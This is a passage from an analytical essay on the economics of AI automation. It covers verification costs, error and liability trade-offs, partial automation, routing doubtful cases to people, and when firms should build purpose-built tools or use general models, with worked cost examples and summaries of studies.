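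Error rates and checking time also vary among paperwork tasks. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six document tasks from financial services. The models copied fields from fund documents without error, but correctly reconciled account balances with lists of transactions only about 80 percent of the time. A reviewer can compare a copied fee with the original in seconds, whereas checking a reconciliation may mean repeating the arithmetic. Ahuja argues that AI can pay for itself even when people check all its output, provided that checking is much cheaper than doing the work. The sample was small, and most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

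Checks can be wrong. One of Ahuja's answer keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category, so two models lost marks for correct answers. All the automated checks passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible.

Catalini and colleagues' formula also leaves out q, the machine's error rate. If q falls far enough, a firm can reasonably stop checking, so expensive verification need not limit automation forever. But the firm first has to show that q is low enough, which takes many checked cases when errors are expensive. Verification will therefore probably remain a constraint on work where mistakes are costly or slow to appear, but much less of one on routine work with cheap tests.

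### Errors in customer service

Customer service is a useful test because companies record whether customers come back with the same problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a randomized experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and they could take over from it at any time. The other workers handled all their chats themselves.

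The AI shortened the average chat and had little effect on whether customers returned within a week, but ratings fell substantially for the chats it was eligible to handle. Human help preserved quality when the AI got stuck on a technical problem but worked less well when the customer was already annoyed, partly because workers put less effort into those chats. A firm that measured only time and repeat contacts would have missed most of this drop in quality.

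Workers also gave more attention to the chats that the AI couldn't handle, and service across all chats became faster without a material change in quality. But Alibaba paid workers for each chat, including those the AI resolved, so the time saved didn't automatically reduce its wage bill.

More recent results look better. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day trial of a new support agent against a company's existing bot. The share of automated service rose from 63.3 to 80.8 percent, and operators spent 30.4 percent less time per customer. Fewer customers returned within 48 hours, and the share of reviewed interactions with an error fell from 25.9 to 9.3 percent. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, experts found critical errors in 0.7 percent. The trial compared the agent only with another bot, so it doesn't show how often people would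 have made the same mistakes.

These error rates allow a rough estimate of how much errors can reduce the saving. Suppose an operator costs $3.00 per conversation and the agent $0.30, an ordinary error costs $5, and a critical error costs an additional $200. These prices are invented, and the estimate treats each segment as a conversation and ignores operators' own errors.

| Item | Per conversation |
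|---|---|
| Saving before errors | $2.70 |
| Errors at $5, in 9.3% of cases | −$0.47 |
| Critical errors at $200, in 0.7% of cases | −$1.40 |
| Saving after errors | $0.83 |

Errors take away over two thirds of the saving, and critical errors account for most of that loss. The 95 percent confidence interval for the critical error rate runs from 0.3 to 1.6 percent. At the lower end the company would save about $1.63 per conversation, and at the upper end it would lose about $0.97. A review of 722 segments is therefore too small to show whether the agent would save money at these prices.

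### Errors that people make too

Comparing the machine's average error rate with the clerk's isn't enough to estimate e, because the two may make different kinds of mistake. The error cost is better written as

e = (machine's error rate × average loss) − (worker's error rate × average loss)

with a separate average loss for each. Suppose the clerk makes a mistake on 3 percent of invoices and each costs $20, while the machine makes one on 1 percent and each costs $500, because it sometimes pays a bill meant for another company. The machine makes a third as many mistakes, but they cost $5.00 per invoice instead of $0.60, so e is $4.40. If its mistakes also cost $20, e would be −$0.40, and better quality would add to the saving.

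Machine errors may also come in clusters. A tired clerk might misread one invoice, but a system that misreads a supplier's new layout may get every invoice from that supplier wrong until somebody notices. The clerk and the system can have the same average error rate even though their largest losses are very different.

### Rare large losses and liability

A loss of $50 on 1 invoice in 100 and a loss of $5 million on 1 in 10 million both have an expected cost of $0.50 per invoice. A firm would see the small loss in its accounts within days, but it could use the system for decades before the large one bankrupted it.

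Casoria and colleagues calculated how often a security center could afford such a loss, using an average cost of $10.22 million for a data breach in the United States. Running their most accurate model without human review paid only if it caused fewer than about one extra breach every seven years. Their center has about 208 incidents a day that need attention, so this is one extra breach in roughly 530,000 incidents.

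The center couldn't establish this from its own experience in any reasonable time. It would need about 21 years without an extra breach to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in seven years. Simulated attacks would give an answer sooner, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers anticipated.

Preparing for rare failures also costs money in years without one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) deals with organizations whose usual means of checking suddenly stops working. People can reliably take over only if they have kept up their skills, and the cost of that practice belongs in the yearly upkeep M.

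Liability determines how much of a loss the firm counts. In the invoice example, checking pays only if a missed error costs the firm more than about $21. If an error does $50 of damage but the firm bears only $15 of it, the firm will save money by not checking, even though the check would prevent more damage than it costs. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms likewise verify less as their share of the harm shrinks and stop when it reaches zero. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would raise the verification budget B by making firms pay for the damage.

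They also expect sellers of AI to compete by promising to cover the cost of failures, which would replace a buyer's rare large loss with a regular fee. If an insurer took over the $0.50 expected loss on each invoice for a fee of $0.80, the break-even volume would rise from 12,900 to about 14,700 invoices a year. A firm that couldn't survive a $5 million loss might reasonably accept that increase.

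## Choosing how much of a task to automate

A firm that can't afford the last few points of accuracy can use partial automation, which means automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. For example, a vision system might narrow 500 possible species to ten, and a zoologist would then pick the right one. Li and colleagues built a model in which the firm chooses how accurate its system should be by comparing the costs of full, partial and no automation.

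### Why a firm might stop partway

The model starts from B, the amount the firm now pays people to do the task. Some of that work is beyond the machine. A camera can show that a truck's oil is low, but a driver also listens to the engine. Let δ be the share of working time that goes to things AI could do, and r the share of that time the system saves. The total cost with AI is then

(1 − δ × r) × B + κ

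where κ is the cost of building, maintaining and running the system. Using AI pays when δ × r × B is greater than κ, and the best level of accuracy is the one that makes the difference largest.

The labor saved grows roughly in proportion to the uncertainty that the system removes, while the cost of removing it grows faster and faster. In Thompson and colleagues' equation, halving the error rate takes about 280 times as many labeled images. The table shows the effect for three firms, using invented numbers. Each firm spends $600,000 a year on engineering regardless of the system's accuracy, and all the work is visual, so δ is 1.

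| Share of labor replaced | Data and computing per year | Result with $0.6 million in wages | Result with $1 million | Result with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | −$320,000 | −$120,000 | $9.38 million |
| 80% | $60,000 | −$180,000 | $140,000 | $15.34 million |
| 90% | $140,000 | −$200,000 | $160,000 | $17.26 million |
| 95% | $300,000 | −$330,000 | $50,000 | $18.10 million |
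| 100% | $900,000 | −$900,000 | −$500,000 | $18.50 million |

The firm with $1 million in wages should stop at 90 percent, because automating the next five percentage points would save $50,000 in wages and cost $160,000. The largest firm should automate everything. Volume therefore affects both whether to automate a task and how much of it to automate.

Automating less of the task doesn't help the smallest firm, which loses money at every level of automation. In Li and colleagues' model, engineering costs about $3.4 million over five years, whatever the system's accuracy. Partial automation saves on data and computing, so it mainly helps firms that can already cover the engineering costs.

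### From accuracy to working time

To turn accuracy into hours, Li and colleagues borrowed the idea of entropy from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before looking. It is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that a person would need to ask to find the answer. Two equally likely answers take one question. Five hundred equally likely species take about nine, because each question can halve the list. The formula is

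H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible answer and the sum runs over all of them. If 95 percent of the parts on a conveyor belt are sound, the entropy is only 0.29, because the inspector already has a good idea of the answer. (Li and colleagues use natural logarithms, which change the unit but not the ratios below.)

Some uncertainty remains after a model has examined the image. The usual measure of that uncertainty is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss on a single image is 0.15 if the model gave the right answer a 90 percent chance and 6.6 if it gave it only a 1 percent chance, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

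The share of labor saved is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty, measured as entropy, before anyone looks at the task. H_AI is the uncertainty left after the model has worked on it, and H_req is the uncertainty left after a worker finishes it. H_req is above zero because workers make mistakes too. Once H_AI falls to H_req, r is 1 and nobody else needs to look at the task.

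Suppose a system narrows 500 equally likely species to ten, also equally likely, and the zoologist must end up certain. The system has removed 5.6 of the 9 questions, so r is 63 percent. Each halving of the list saves the same amount of time, about a ninth of the zoologist's total.

The evidence for this link comes mostly from psychology. The Hick–Hyman law, based on experiments from the early 1950s, holds that the time people take to choose rises linearly with entropy, and later studies found similar patterns in reading. Those decisions take seconds or less, so it seems a stretch to apply the findings to reading an x-ray or inspecting a vehicle, where some of the time goes to opening the file and getting oriented. If identifying an animal takes six minutes and two of those go to finding and opening the photographs, a shortlist that removes 63 percent of the uncertainty saves only 42 percent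 of the time.

### Simple and complex tasks

Li and colleagues measured the cost side by fine-tuning a Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model, in 80 settings. They first trained it on 500 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept another 500 kinds for the tests. The settings combined four levels of difficulty (2, 10, 100 or 500 categories), five amounts of data (13 to 1,300 images per category) and four model sizes. They then fitted an equation that predicts the remaining uncertainty from the number of images, the amount of training and the size of the model.

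The table shows the share of labor the equation predicts a system would replace. The small setup has 25,000 images, 200,000 training steps and a model with 250,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The medium setup has 100,000 images, a million training steps and a model with 5 million parameters.

| Number of categories | Small setup | Medium setup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% |
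| 100 | 70% | 89% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 64% |

The medium setup needs four times as many images as the small one and about 100 times as much computing for training. On a two-category task, the extra images and computing replace only another 11 percent of the labor, but on a 500-category task they replace another 40 percent. So a firm that sorts parts into sound and defective gets most of the benefit from a small system, while a firm that identifies species needs a larger system to save half the work.

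Ten categories do slightly better than two. Li and colleagues explain that a harder task also takes people longer, so automation can save more time, and up to about ten categories this outweighs the loss of accuracy. The published savings also seem to be measured against complete certainty, since the equation reproduces them only if H_req is zero. The shares would be higher where an employer accepts some mistakes.

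Two occupations show the same contrast when a whole industry shares each system. Airport security screeners spend about 24 percent of their time on vision tasks with at most 15 categories each, and it pays to automate nearly all of that work. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time on vision tasks, and it pays to automate less than half of that work. The system would replace 72 percent of the work of identifying animals, which requires a single judgment among about 260 categories, but only 12 percent of the work of estimating plant and wildlife populations, which requires ten such judgments.

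### What single firms would automate

To apply the model to the American economy, Li and colleagues needed to know how accurate people are at each task. They surveyed 3,778 domain experts in July and November 2023. These were American adults from the online panel Prolific who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. For each task, an average of ten of them estimated the typical error rate of people who do it and the error rate of someone guessing blindfolded. GPT-4o estimated how many judgments and categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers reviewed its answers.

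If each firm builds its own systems, 10.8 percent of automatable vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Full automation accounts for 2.4 percentage points and partial automation for 8.4. All of this work is at large employers, and more than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing. Choosing a degree of automation therefore matters mostly to firms with large wage bills.

In Li and colleagues' model, partial automation is cheaper than full automation when the last points of accuracy cost more than the remaining wages. It should therefore give way to full automation as data and computing get cheaper or as more workers share a system. When one system serves the whole economy in the model, almost everything is fully automated. These results give some reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than just a stage on the way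 to full automation.

### Why the estimate is lower than 23 percent

Svanberg and colleagues had found that 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. The lower figure is surprising at first, because a firm that can also choose partial automation has more ways to save. Both studies use the same 420 tasks, the same method of estimating firm sizes and the same IBM project as a guide to engineering costs. But Li and colleagues made several assumptions that raise costs or reduce the measured savings:

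| Assumption | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering costs | As in the IBM project | About a fifth higher, in line with wages |
| Accuracy required | The worst an employer would accept | What workers typically achieve |
| New training data | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Pay that counts | The whole task | Only the visual part |

The data assumption may matter most for demanding tasks. After discounting, six new sets of images a year add up to about 27 over five years, compared with about 5.5 in the earlier study. Li and colleagues also assumed that eight people label every image and that each label costs at least 5 cents, even if the firm already has suitable records.

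They also assumed a separate model for each judgment within a task. An inspection with 20 judgments then needs 20 sets of data, and each judgment has to be more accurate than the inspection as a whole. If workers get 5 percent of inspections wrong, each of the 20 models can be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time to match them.

The 10.8 percent figure includes only the labor that a system replaces. If AI takes over 80 percent of a $10 million task, that task adds $8 million to the total. The earlier method would have added either the full $10 million or nothing.

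The two papers don't show how much each change contributes to the fall from 23 to 10.8 percent, because Li and colleagues didn't introduce the changes one at a time. Some of the changes would raise the estimate. Li and colleagues used 2024 wages, which make automation more valuable, and their method may give lower data costs for tasks where Svanberg and colleagues assumed up to $31.25 per image. The two studies also used different equations for accuracy. So the fall doesn't mean that vision systems became less worthwhile between the studies, and it isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth.

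Both are also dated. The survey of workers' error rates is from 2023, though human error rates have probably changed little. The age of the technology is a bigger concern, because the largest model that Li and colleagues tested had 88 million parameters and had learned only from labeled photographs, unlike current general-purpose models. They acknowledge that a ready-made model is already accurate enough for some tasks, and their curve starts too low for those tasks.

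### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Partial automation also requires deciding which part people should do. Li and colleagues assume that the person carries on from wherever the machine stopped, so none of the machine's work is wasted. Another option is to split the cases, with the machine deciding those where its confidence is high and a person deciding the rest.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, with a bonus for correct answers. For each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent were true. If the estimate is x, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever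 is larger.

People were more accurate than the AI when its estimates were uncertain. When it put the chance that a statement was true at 50 percent, no better than a guess, they were right 62 percent of the time. But when the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it. They put too much weight on their own judgment, and they also spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true. The best policy was therefore to have people decide when the estimate was between 33 and 69 percent and let the AI decide the rest.

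| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested five policies, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Showing people the AI's estimate on the doubtful cases added almost nothing. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' assumption, because the participants didn't simply continue from where the AI had stopped.

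The participants were not professional fact-checkers, but a study of radiologists reached a similar conclusion. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends giving each case either to a radiologist or to AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists learn to use the AI's information better.

Whether the human part is worth paying for depends on the cost of the person's time and the cost of a mistake, as well as on accuracy. Participants took about 47 seconds per statement, which costs 26 cents at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour. For a statement on which the AI can only guess, a person raises the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points. Paying for that judgment is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about $2.20. The threshold rises quickly as the AI becomes more confident, because the person improves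 accuracy by less.

People also add less when the model is better. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the newer model, the most accurate policy sent far fewer statements to people. The share was still substantial, but the policy was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. A firm that has to pay those people would probably do better to automate the whole task, unless mistakes are very expensive.

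*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. People often overlook how much of their own information the AI already has, so they count the same evidence twice. In the paper's model, this eventually makes a person with AI assistance perform worse than AI alone. People would always add something if they combined their information with the AI's perfectly, so the result depends on how well they can learn to do that.

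Splitting the cases also has a fixed cost. Before the firm can decide which cases to leave to the machine, it has to measure how often the machine is right at each level of confidence. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a minimum amount of expert evaluation for this. If the clerk in the invoice example had to process 1,000 invoices by hand for comparison, at $4.00 each, the $4,000 would raise the break-even volume by about 500 invoices a year.

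### Checking only the end of a chain

A firm can also divide a task by its steps. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing a step. A person can do it by hand, AI can do it and a person can review the result, or AI can do it and pass the result to its next step without review. The last option creates the chains described earlier, where a person checks only the final step.

In their model, the person keeps asking the AI to try again until the whole chain succeeds. If t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q₁ to qₙ are its chances of success at each step, the expected human time is

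t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

An extra step leaves t unchanged but lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.

In an invented example, an analyst fetches sales figures and then drafts a report about them. Fetching takes 8 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt takes the analyst 9 minutes of giving instructions and checking the figures, and succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the expected time is 10 minutes. Considered alone, this step should stay with the analyst. Drafting takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt takes 10 minutes of the analyst's attention and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the expected time is 12.5 minutes.

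| Arrangement | Analyst's expected time |
|---|---|
| Analyst does both steps | 68 minutes |
| AI does both, with a check after each | 22.5 minutes |
| Analyst fetches, AI drafts | 20.5 minutes |
| AI does both, with one check at the end | 13.9 minutes |

The chain takes 10 / (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 13.9 minutes. Including the fetching step in it adds only 1.4 minutes of the analyst's time, while fetching by hand takes 8 minutes. As in the earlier invoice chain, the firm should automate this step even though it isn't worth automating alone.

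This remains true as long as the AI fetches the right figures more than about 61 percent of the time. Raising that rate from 40 to 60 percent would change nothing, but a further small improvement would move the step to the AI. Demirer and colleagues argue that this is one reason better AI may have little visible effect for a while and then cause firms to reorganize several steps at once.

The order of the steps matters too. In one example, a job has ten steps, and each takes 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to manage with AI. The AI always succeeds at five of the steps and succeeds 10 percent of the time at the other five. The whole job takes 50 minutes by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI for the easy ones cuts this to 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, they form a single chain that takes 1 minute to manage, and the job takes 26 minutes. Both jobs would get the same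 score on a measure of exposure.

Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI do the background research, find examples and draft the slides in one block, then check the slides. A tutor does similar things between the student's questions, so AI can do fewer of them in a row. Their data fit this pattern. AI does a substantially smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it are more scattered, even when the number of such steps is the same. As with their other findings, a language model supplied the order of the steps.

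The formula assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If the steps tend to fail together, the whole chain may succeed more often than the formula implies. The formula is too optimistic if the AI makes the same mistake on every attempt.

A more serious problem is that the person has to recognize a failure at any step in the chain from the final output alone. A report can read well even though its figures are wrong. Suppose the analyst's final check catches every badly drafted report but misses half of those drafted well from the wrong figures. About 5 percent of accepted reports would then be wrong. Compared with fetching the figures by hand, the chain still saves about 7 minutes per report, worth $4.90 at $40 an hour. But if a wrong report costs the firm more than about $93, the analyst should go back to fetching the figures by hand.

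## Choosing between a general model and a purpose-built tool

A firm that has decided to automate some or all of a task can usually do so in several ways. These differ mainly in how much the firm pays upfront and how much it pays per use.

| Option | What the firm pays for in advance | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a general-purpose model each time | Writing instructions and giving the model access to files | The model's full price, and often more checking |
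| Having a model write a program | Writing, testing and repairing the program | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning a small model | Labeled examples, training and a computer to run the model | A fraction of a large model's price |
| Building a full system | Months of engineering | Low, with few errors if the engineers do it well |

### The lowest cost line

If an option has a yearly fixed cost A and each use costs k, including running, checking and errors, then a year's work costs

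A + k × V

On a graph with volume along the bottom, this is a straight line that starts at height A and has slope k. Doing the work by hand is also a line, which starts at zero and rises by h for each use. At any volume, the firm should choose whichever line is lowest. Two lines cross at

V = (A₂ − A₁) / (k₁ − k₂)

This is the same rule as for choosing between conventional automation and RPA, written with costs instead of savings.

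Suppose the accounts department could also give its invoices to a general-purpose model with only written instructions. Setup and upkeep cost $2,000 a year. Running the model costs $0.40 per invoice, the clerk needs two minutes to check each one ($1.33), and 2 invoices in 100 still go wrong at $50 each ($1.00 per invoice). These per-invoice costs add up to $2.73, which is $1.27 less than the clerk's $4.00. The numbers are invented, like those for the $32,000-a-year system, and both sets leave out the cost of redoing invoices when the clerk catches a mistake.

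The general model has a fixed cost of $2,000 a year and saves $1.27 per invoice, so it breaks even at about 1,600 invoices a year. The purpose-built system costs $30,000 a year more and saves another $1.36 per invoice, so it saves more overall than the general model above about 22,000 invoices a year.

| Invoices a year | By hand | General model | Purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **$4,000** | $4,730 | $33,370 |
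| 10,000 | $40,000 | **$29,300** | $45,700 |
| 15,000 | $60,000 | **$42,950** | $52,550 |
| 50,000 | $200,000 | $138,500 | **$100,500** |

Above 12,200 invoices, the purpose-built system still costs less than the clerk, but that is no longer enough to justify building it, because a firm with 15,000 invoices would be $9,600 a year better off with the general model.

As with RPA, a middle option may never be the cheapest. Suppose a fine-tuned model costs $12,000 a year. If it saves $2.00 per invoice, it is the cheapest choice between about 13,700 and 31,700 invoices a year. If it saves only $1.70, it costs less than the clerk above 7,100 invoices, but one of the other two systems is always cheaper. It has to save more than about $1.72 per invoice to be the cheapest choice at some volume.

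### Having a model write a program

A firm that has an AI agent perform the same procedure every day pays for it to work out the same steps each time. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) had a model study a simplified copy of a web page once and write a list of instructions, which ordinary software then followed without the model. The model's part, which Chundru calls compilation, cost between $0.002 and $0.092 each time across the five models compared.

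The model produced a usable program in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business profiles, 8 of 10 at filling in forms, and 47 of 50 at identifying the software behind a website. The usable programs gave correct results 95 to 98 percent of the time. Chundru estimates that an agent that reread the page at every step would cost $150 for 500 profiles, or $15 with good caching, but calculated both figures from assumed token counts without running such an agent.

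García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, measured both the cost of building purpose-built programs and the savings from using them. They recorded an agent doing three kinds of everyday task, such as moving an alarm, and had a second agent turn the records into programs. On 30 new cases, the programs succeeded every time and the first agent succeeded 29 times. The programs' median cost per run was 98 times lower than the agent's. Recording the runs and writing the programs cost 6 to 13 cents per program, so each program paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs.

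These break-even points include only the cost of the models. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each program, the break-even points rise to between 1,700 and 4,400 runs, because the agent cost less than half a cent per run. A program pays off sooner when it replaces a more expensive agent. If the agent cost 30 cents per run, as in Chundru's estimate without caching, about 23 runs would cover the cost of the same review.

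Some tasks can't be reduced to a program. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of extracting key fields from 5,680 invoices. A program that used only fixed text patterns extracted 20.3 percent of the fields correctly, compared with 80.0 percent for a model that read every invoice. A program that called the model just to read the fields also got 80.0 percent, but a firm using it would still pay for the model on every invoice. The fixed patterns had to work across the layouts of hundreds of suppliers, so a program for one large supplier might do much better. A firm could use such programs for its biggest suppliers and the general model for the rest.

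### When the page changes

A program can also fail because it was built from too few examples. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave their compiler one recorded run instead of three, its programs solved only 4 of 10 new alarm requests and 2 of 10 requests about songs. Details specific to the recorded request had been built into the programs as part of the procedure.

Later changes are harder to prevent. A web program may look for a button that the site's owner has since renamed or moved. Chundru argues that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, so the cost of rewriting programs is negligible, but gives no data on how often the programs broke. The cost also depends on how many programs the firm has. Suppose it collects invoices from 50 suppliers' websites, each site changes twice a year, and each repair takes half an hour at $40 an hour. Repairs cost $2,000 a year. If the programs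 save $0.40 per invoice in model costs, the firm needs 5,000 invoices a year to cover the repairs.

A program that stops costs less than one that continues with the wrong data. If a supplier's page switches from showing the total after tax to showing the total before tax, a program may copy the wrong number for weeks.

Keeping the general model as a backup limits the damage when a purpose-built program fails. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud network team does this with network faults. An agent handles each new kind of fault. After at least ten successful runs that mostly follow the same steps, the system locks in the procedure and calls a model only at certain points. After at least 50 more successful runs and a human review, an ordinary program takes over. One program failed when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, so the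 system went back to the version with model calls until the program was reliable again.

Over eight months, programs without a model came to handle about 45 percent of runs. The cost of AI per fault fell by more than 70 percent while the number of faults roughly doubled. Malik had no control group, so cheaper tokens may have contributed. But at the midpoints of the paper's token ranges, the new mix of runs uses about 72 percent fewer tokens than having an agent do everything, which is enough to explain a fall of that size.

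### Fine-tuning a small model

In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to read head scan reports and record whether any bleeding was recent or old. GPT-4o labeled the 2,000 reports used for training. On 100 test reports, the small model scored 0.845 and GPT-4o scored 0.850, where 1 means no missed findings and no false ones. GPT-4o cost $0.0024 per report, while the small model cost $0.00016 on the hospital's own hardware.

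The study estimates that the model cost $6 to build and, with that cost spread over three years, breaks even at about 900 reports a year. At that volume the hospital saves $2 a year, which covers one year's share of the cost. If all 20 of the study's training runs are charged to the project, the break-even point rises to about 10,500 reports a year.

Even this calculation leaves out most of the spending. Radiologists labeled 200 reports for validation and testing, and someone had to design and run the training. If this work cost $3,000 (an invented figure), the break-even point would be well over 400,000 reports a year, although a careful hospital would need some of the same labels to test GPT-4o. The calculation also counts the cost of the $8,000 graphics processor only while it is working, which is 12 minutes for 900 reports. A hospital that bought the processor for this task alone would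 need about 1.1 million reports a year to recover its price. Mansuri and colleagues had better reasons than cost for running their own model, since it keeps patients' records inside the hospital and doesn't change when a supplier updates its software.

Cheap ready-made models have further weakened the financial case for fine-tuning. Jev, released in 2026, chooses among options the user supplies and can't write text. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that a fine-tuned open model needed 250 to 8,000 labeled examples to match Jev, depending on the subject, and that on one dataset no number they tried was enough. If each label cost 50 cents (an invented figure), those examples would cost $125 to $4,000. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) puts Jev's price at $27 per million decisions, so the same money would buy 4.6 million to 148 million decisions.

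The price gap between ready-made models can be just as unimportant. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026), sorting 1,000 customer requests cost $0.09 with Jev and $0.29 with the cheapest model that writes text, and accuracy was almost the same. A contact center with a million requests a year would save $200 a year by switching to Jev.

Accuracy usually matters more than price. In the *LLM-as-Jev* comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2,477 per million decisions, over 90 times as much as Jev, but was right 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent for Jev. Sol is therefore worth its higher price once a mistake costs more than about 3 cents.

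### Agents that build their own tools

If an agent could build a cheap tool without help from engineers, the fixed cost of a purpose-built tool would fall sharply. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested this with ten models and three tasks:

- extracting facts such as the material from 4.8 million product listings
- judging how well products matched 2.6 million shopping searches
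- detecting AI-written text among 5.6 million documents

Each agent received all the cases with the answers removed, a graphics processor, ten hours and a budget of 5 million tokens. The token budget was far too small for the agent to read every case with its own model, so it had to find a method that used fewer tokens, such as writing a program or training a small model. Each model tried each task twice, for 60 runs in total.

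In the best results, Claude Opus 5 scored an average of 0.461 on the product listings for $31, compared with 0.483 for an estimated $27,914 if it had read every listing itself. On the shopping searches, it scored 0.499 for $26, compared with 0.609 for $17,273.

In 48 of the 60 runs, the tool was clearly less accurate than the model that built it. A simple script with the same token budget beat the agents in 31 runs. It had a model label random examples, then trained a small model on them. In eight runs, the agent used up its tokens without delivering a complete set of answers. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it should watch its budget, then started a labeling job that used up the remaining tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once saw the first 49 lines of a file with millions of lines, took them for the whole task and stopped. The token limit accounted for little of the poor accuracy. When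 the researchers repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit and let them continue, the number of clearly worse tools fell only from 48 to 47.

A firm may be able to work around this failure rate by making several attempts and keeping the best tool. Only six runs kept at least 95 percent of the model's own score, but ten attempts at $30 each would cost $300, far less than $27,914. The firm would need a sample of cases with known answers to tell which tool was good, and labeling that sample might well cost more than the attempts.

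The lost accuracy can be a bigger expense. Reading the shopping searches directly costs about two thirds of a cent each, so the $26 tool recovers its cost after about 4,000 searches if mistakes cost nothing. But if the tool makes 5 more mistakes per 100 searches (an invented rate), direct reading is cheaper whenever a mistake costs more than about 13 cents.

### A custom agent and a general one at Volvo

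The vehicle maker Volvo Group provides a real case of two crossing cost lines. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent Volvo built to test its vehicles' touchscreens with Claude Code and OpenCode, two general agent programs designed mainly for software development. The researchers gave them the same tools for operating the screens and compared them on the same models.

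On 66 vehicle tests that spelled out each step, every setup succeeded in 55 to 61 percent of runs. On Google Maps tasks that stated only a goal, the general programs succeeded 9 to 28 percentage points more often than purpose-built ones, mainly because they recovered better from their mistakes.

The general programs cost 1.9 to 10.7 times as much per task as Volvo's agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a vehicle test cost $4.97 in Claude Code and $0.46 in Volvo's agent. Volvo's agent gives the model a short summary at each step, whereas the general programs keep sending it the whole session's growing history.

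Yet Khoee and colleagues estimated that switching to a general program would cut Volvo's total monthly cost by 3 to 66 percent. Upkeep of the custom agent takes about half of one full-time engineer's hours, and they expected a general program to need only a tenth. At 60 tests a night, the general program's extra computing would cost 6 to 39 percent of what a full-time engineer costs, depending on the program and model, which is less than the 40 percent saved on upkeep. Since computing costs rise with the number of tests, the custom agent would become cheaper again at between about 60 and 400 tests a night.

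The lower end of that range leaves almost no margin. If upkeep of the general program took a fifth of an engineer's time instead of a tenth, the most expensive setup would cost more than Volvo's own agent. The tenth is a forecast, because testers hadn't yet started using the general programs. The estimate also leaves out the testers' time, including the time they spend investigating failures by hand. Repeated runs gave inconsistent results for 5 to 9 percent of vehicle tests with the general programs, compared with 2 to 3 percent with Volvo's agent.

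### Tools that newer models overtake

Volvo's engineers built their own agent because no capable general one existed at the time. Their agent still works as well as it did, but they have to maintain it themselves, while other companies now maintain general agents that anyone can use. Khoee and colleagues call this ecosystem-induced technical debt, meaning that a sound investment becomes a burden because the alternatives improve.

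If the purpose-built system in the invoice example becomes obsolete after one year instead of three, it costs $72,000 a year and becomes cheaper than the general model only at about 51,500 invoices instead of 22,000.

A better general model also changes the comparison directly. Suppose a new one matches the purpose-built system, with one minute of checking per invoice and 1 invoice in 100 going wrong. The only difference per invoice is then $0.20 in running cost, which falling token prices would shrink. At $0.20 per invoice, the purpose-built system would need 150,000 invoices a year to justify its extra fixed cost.

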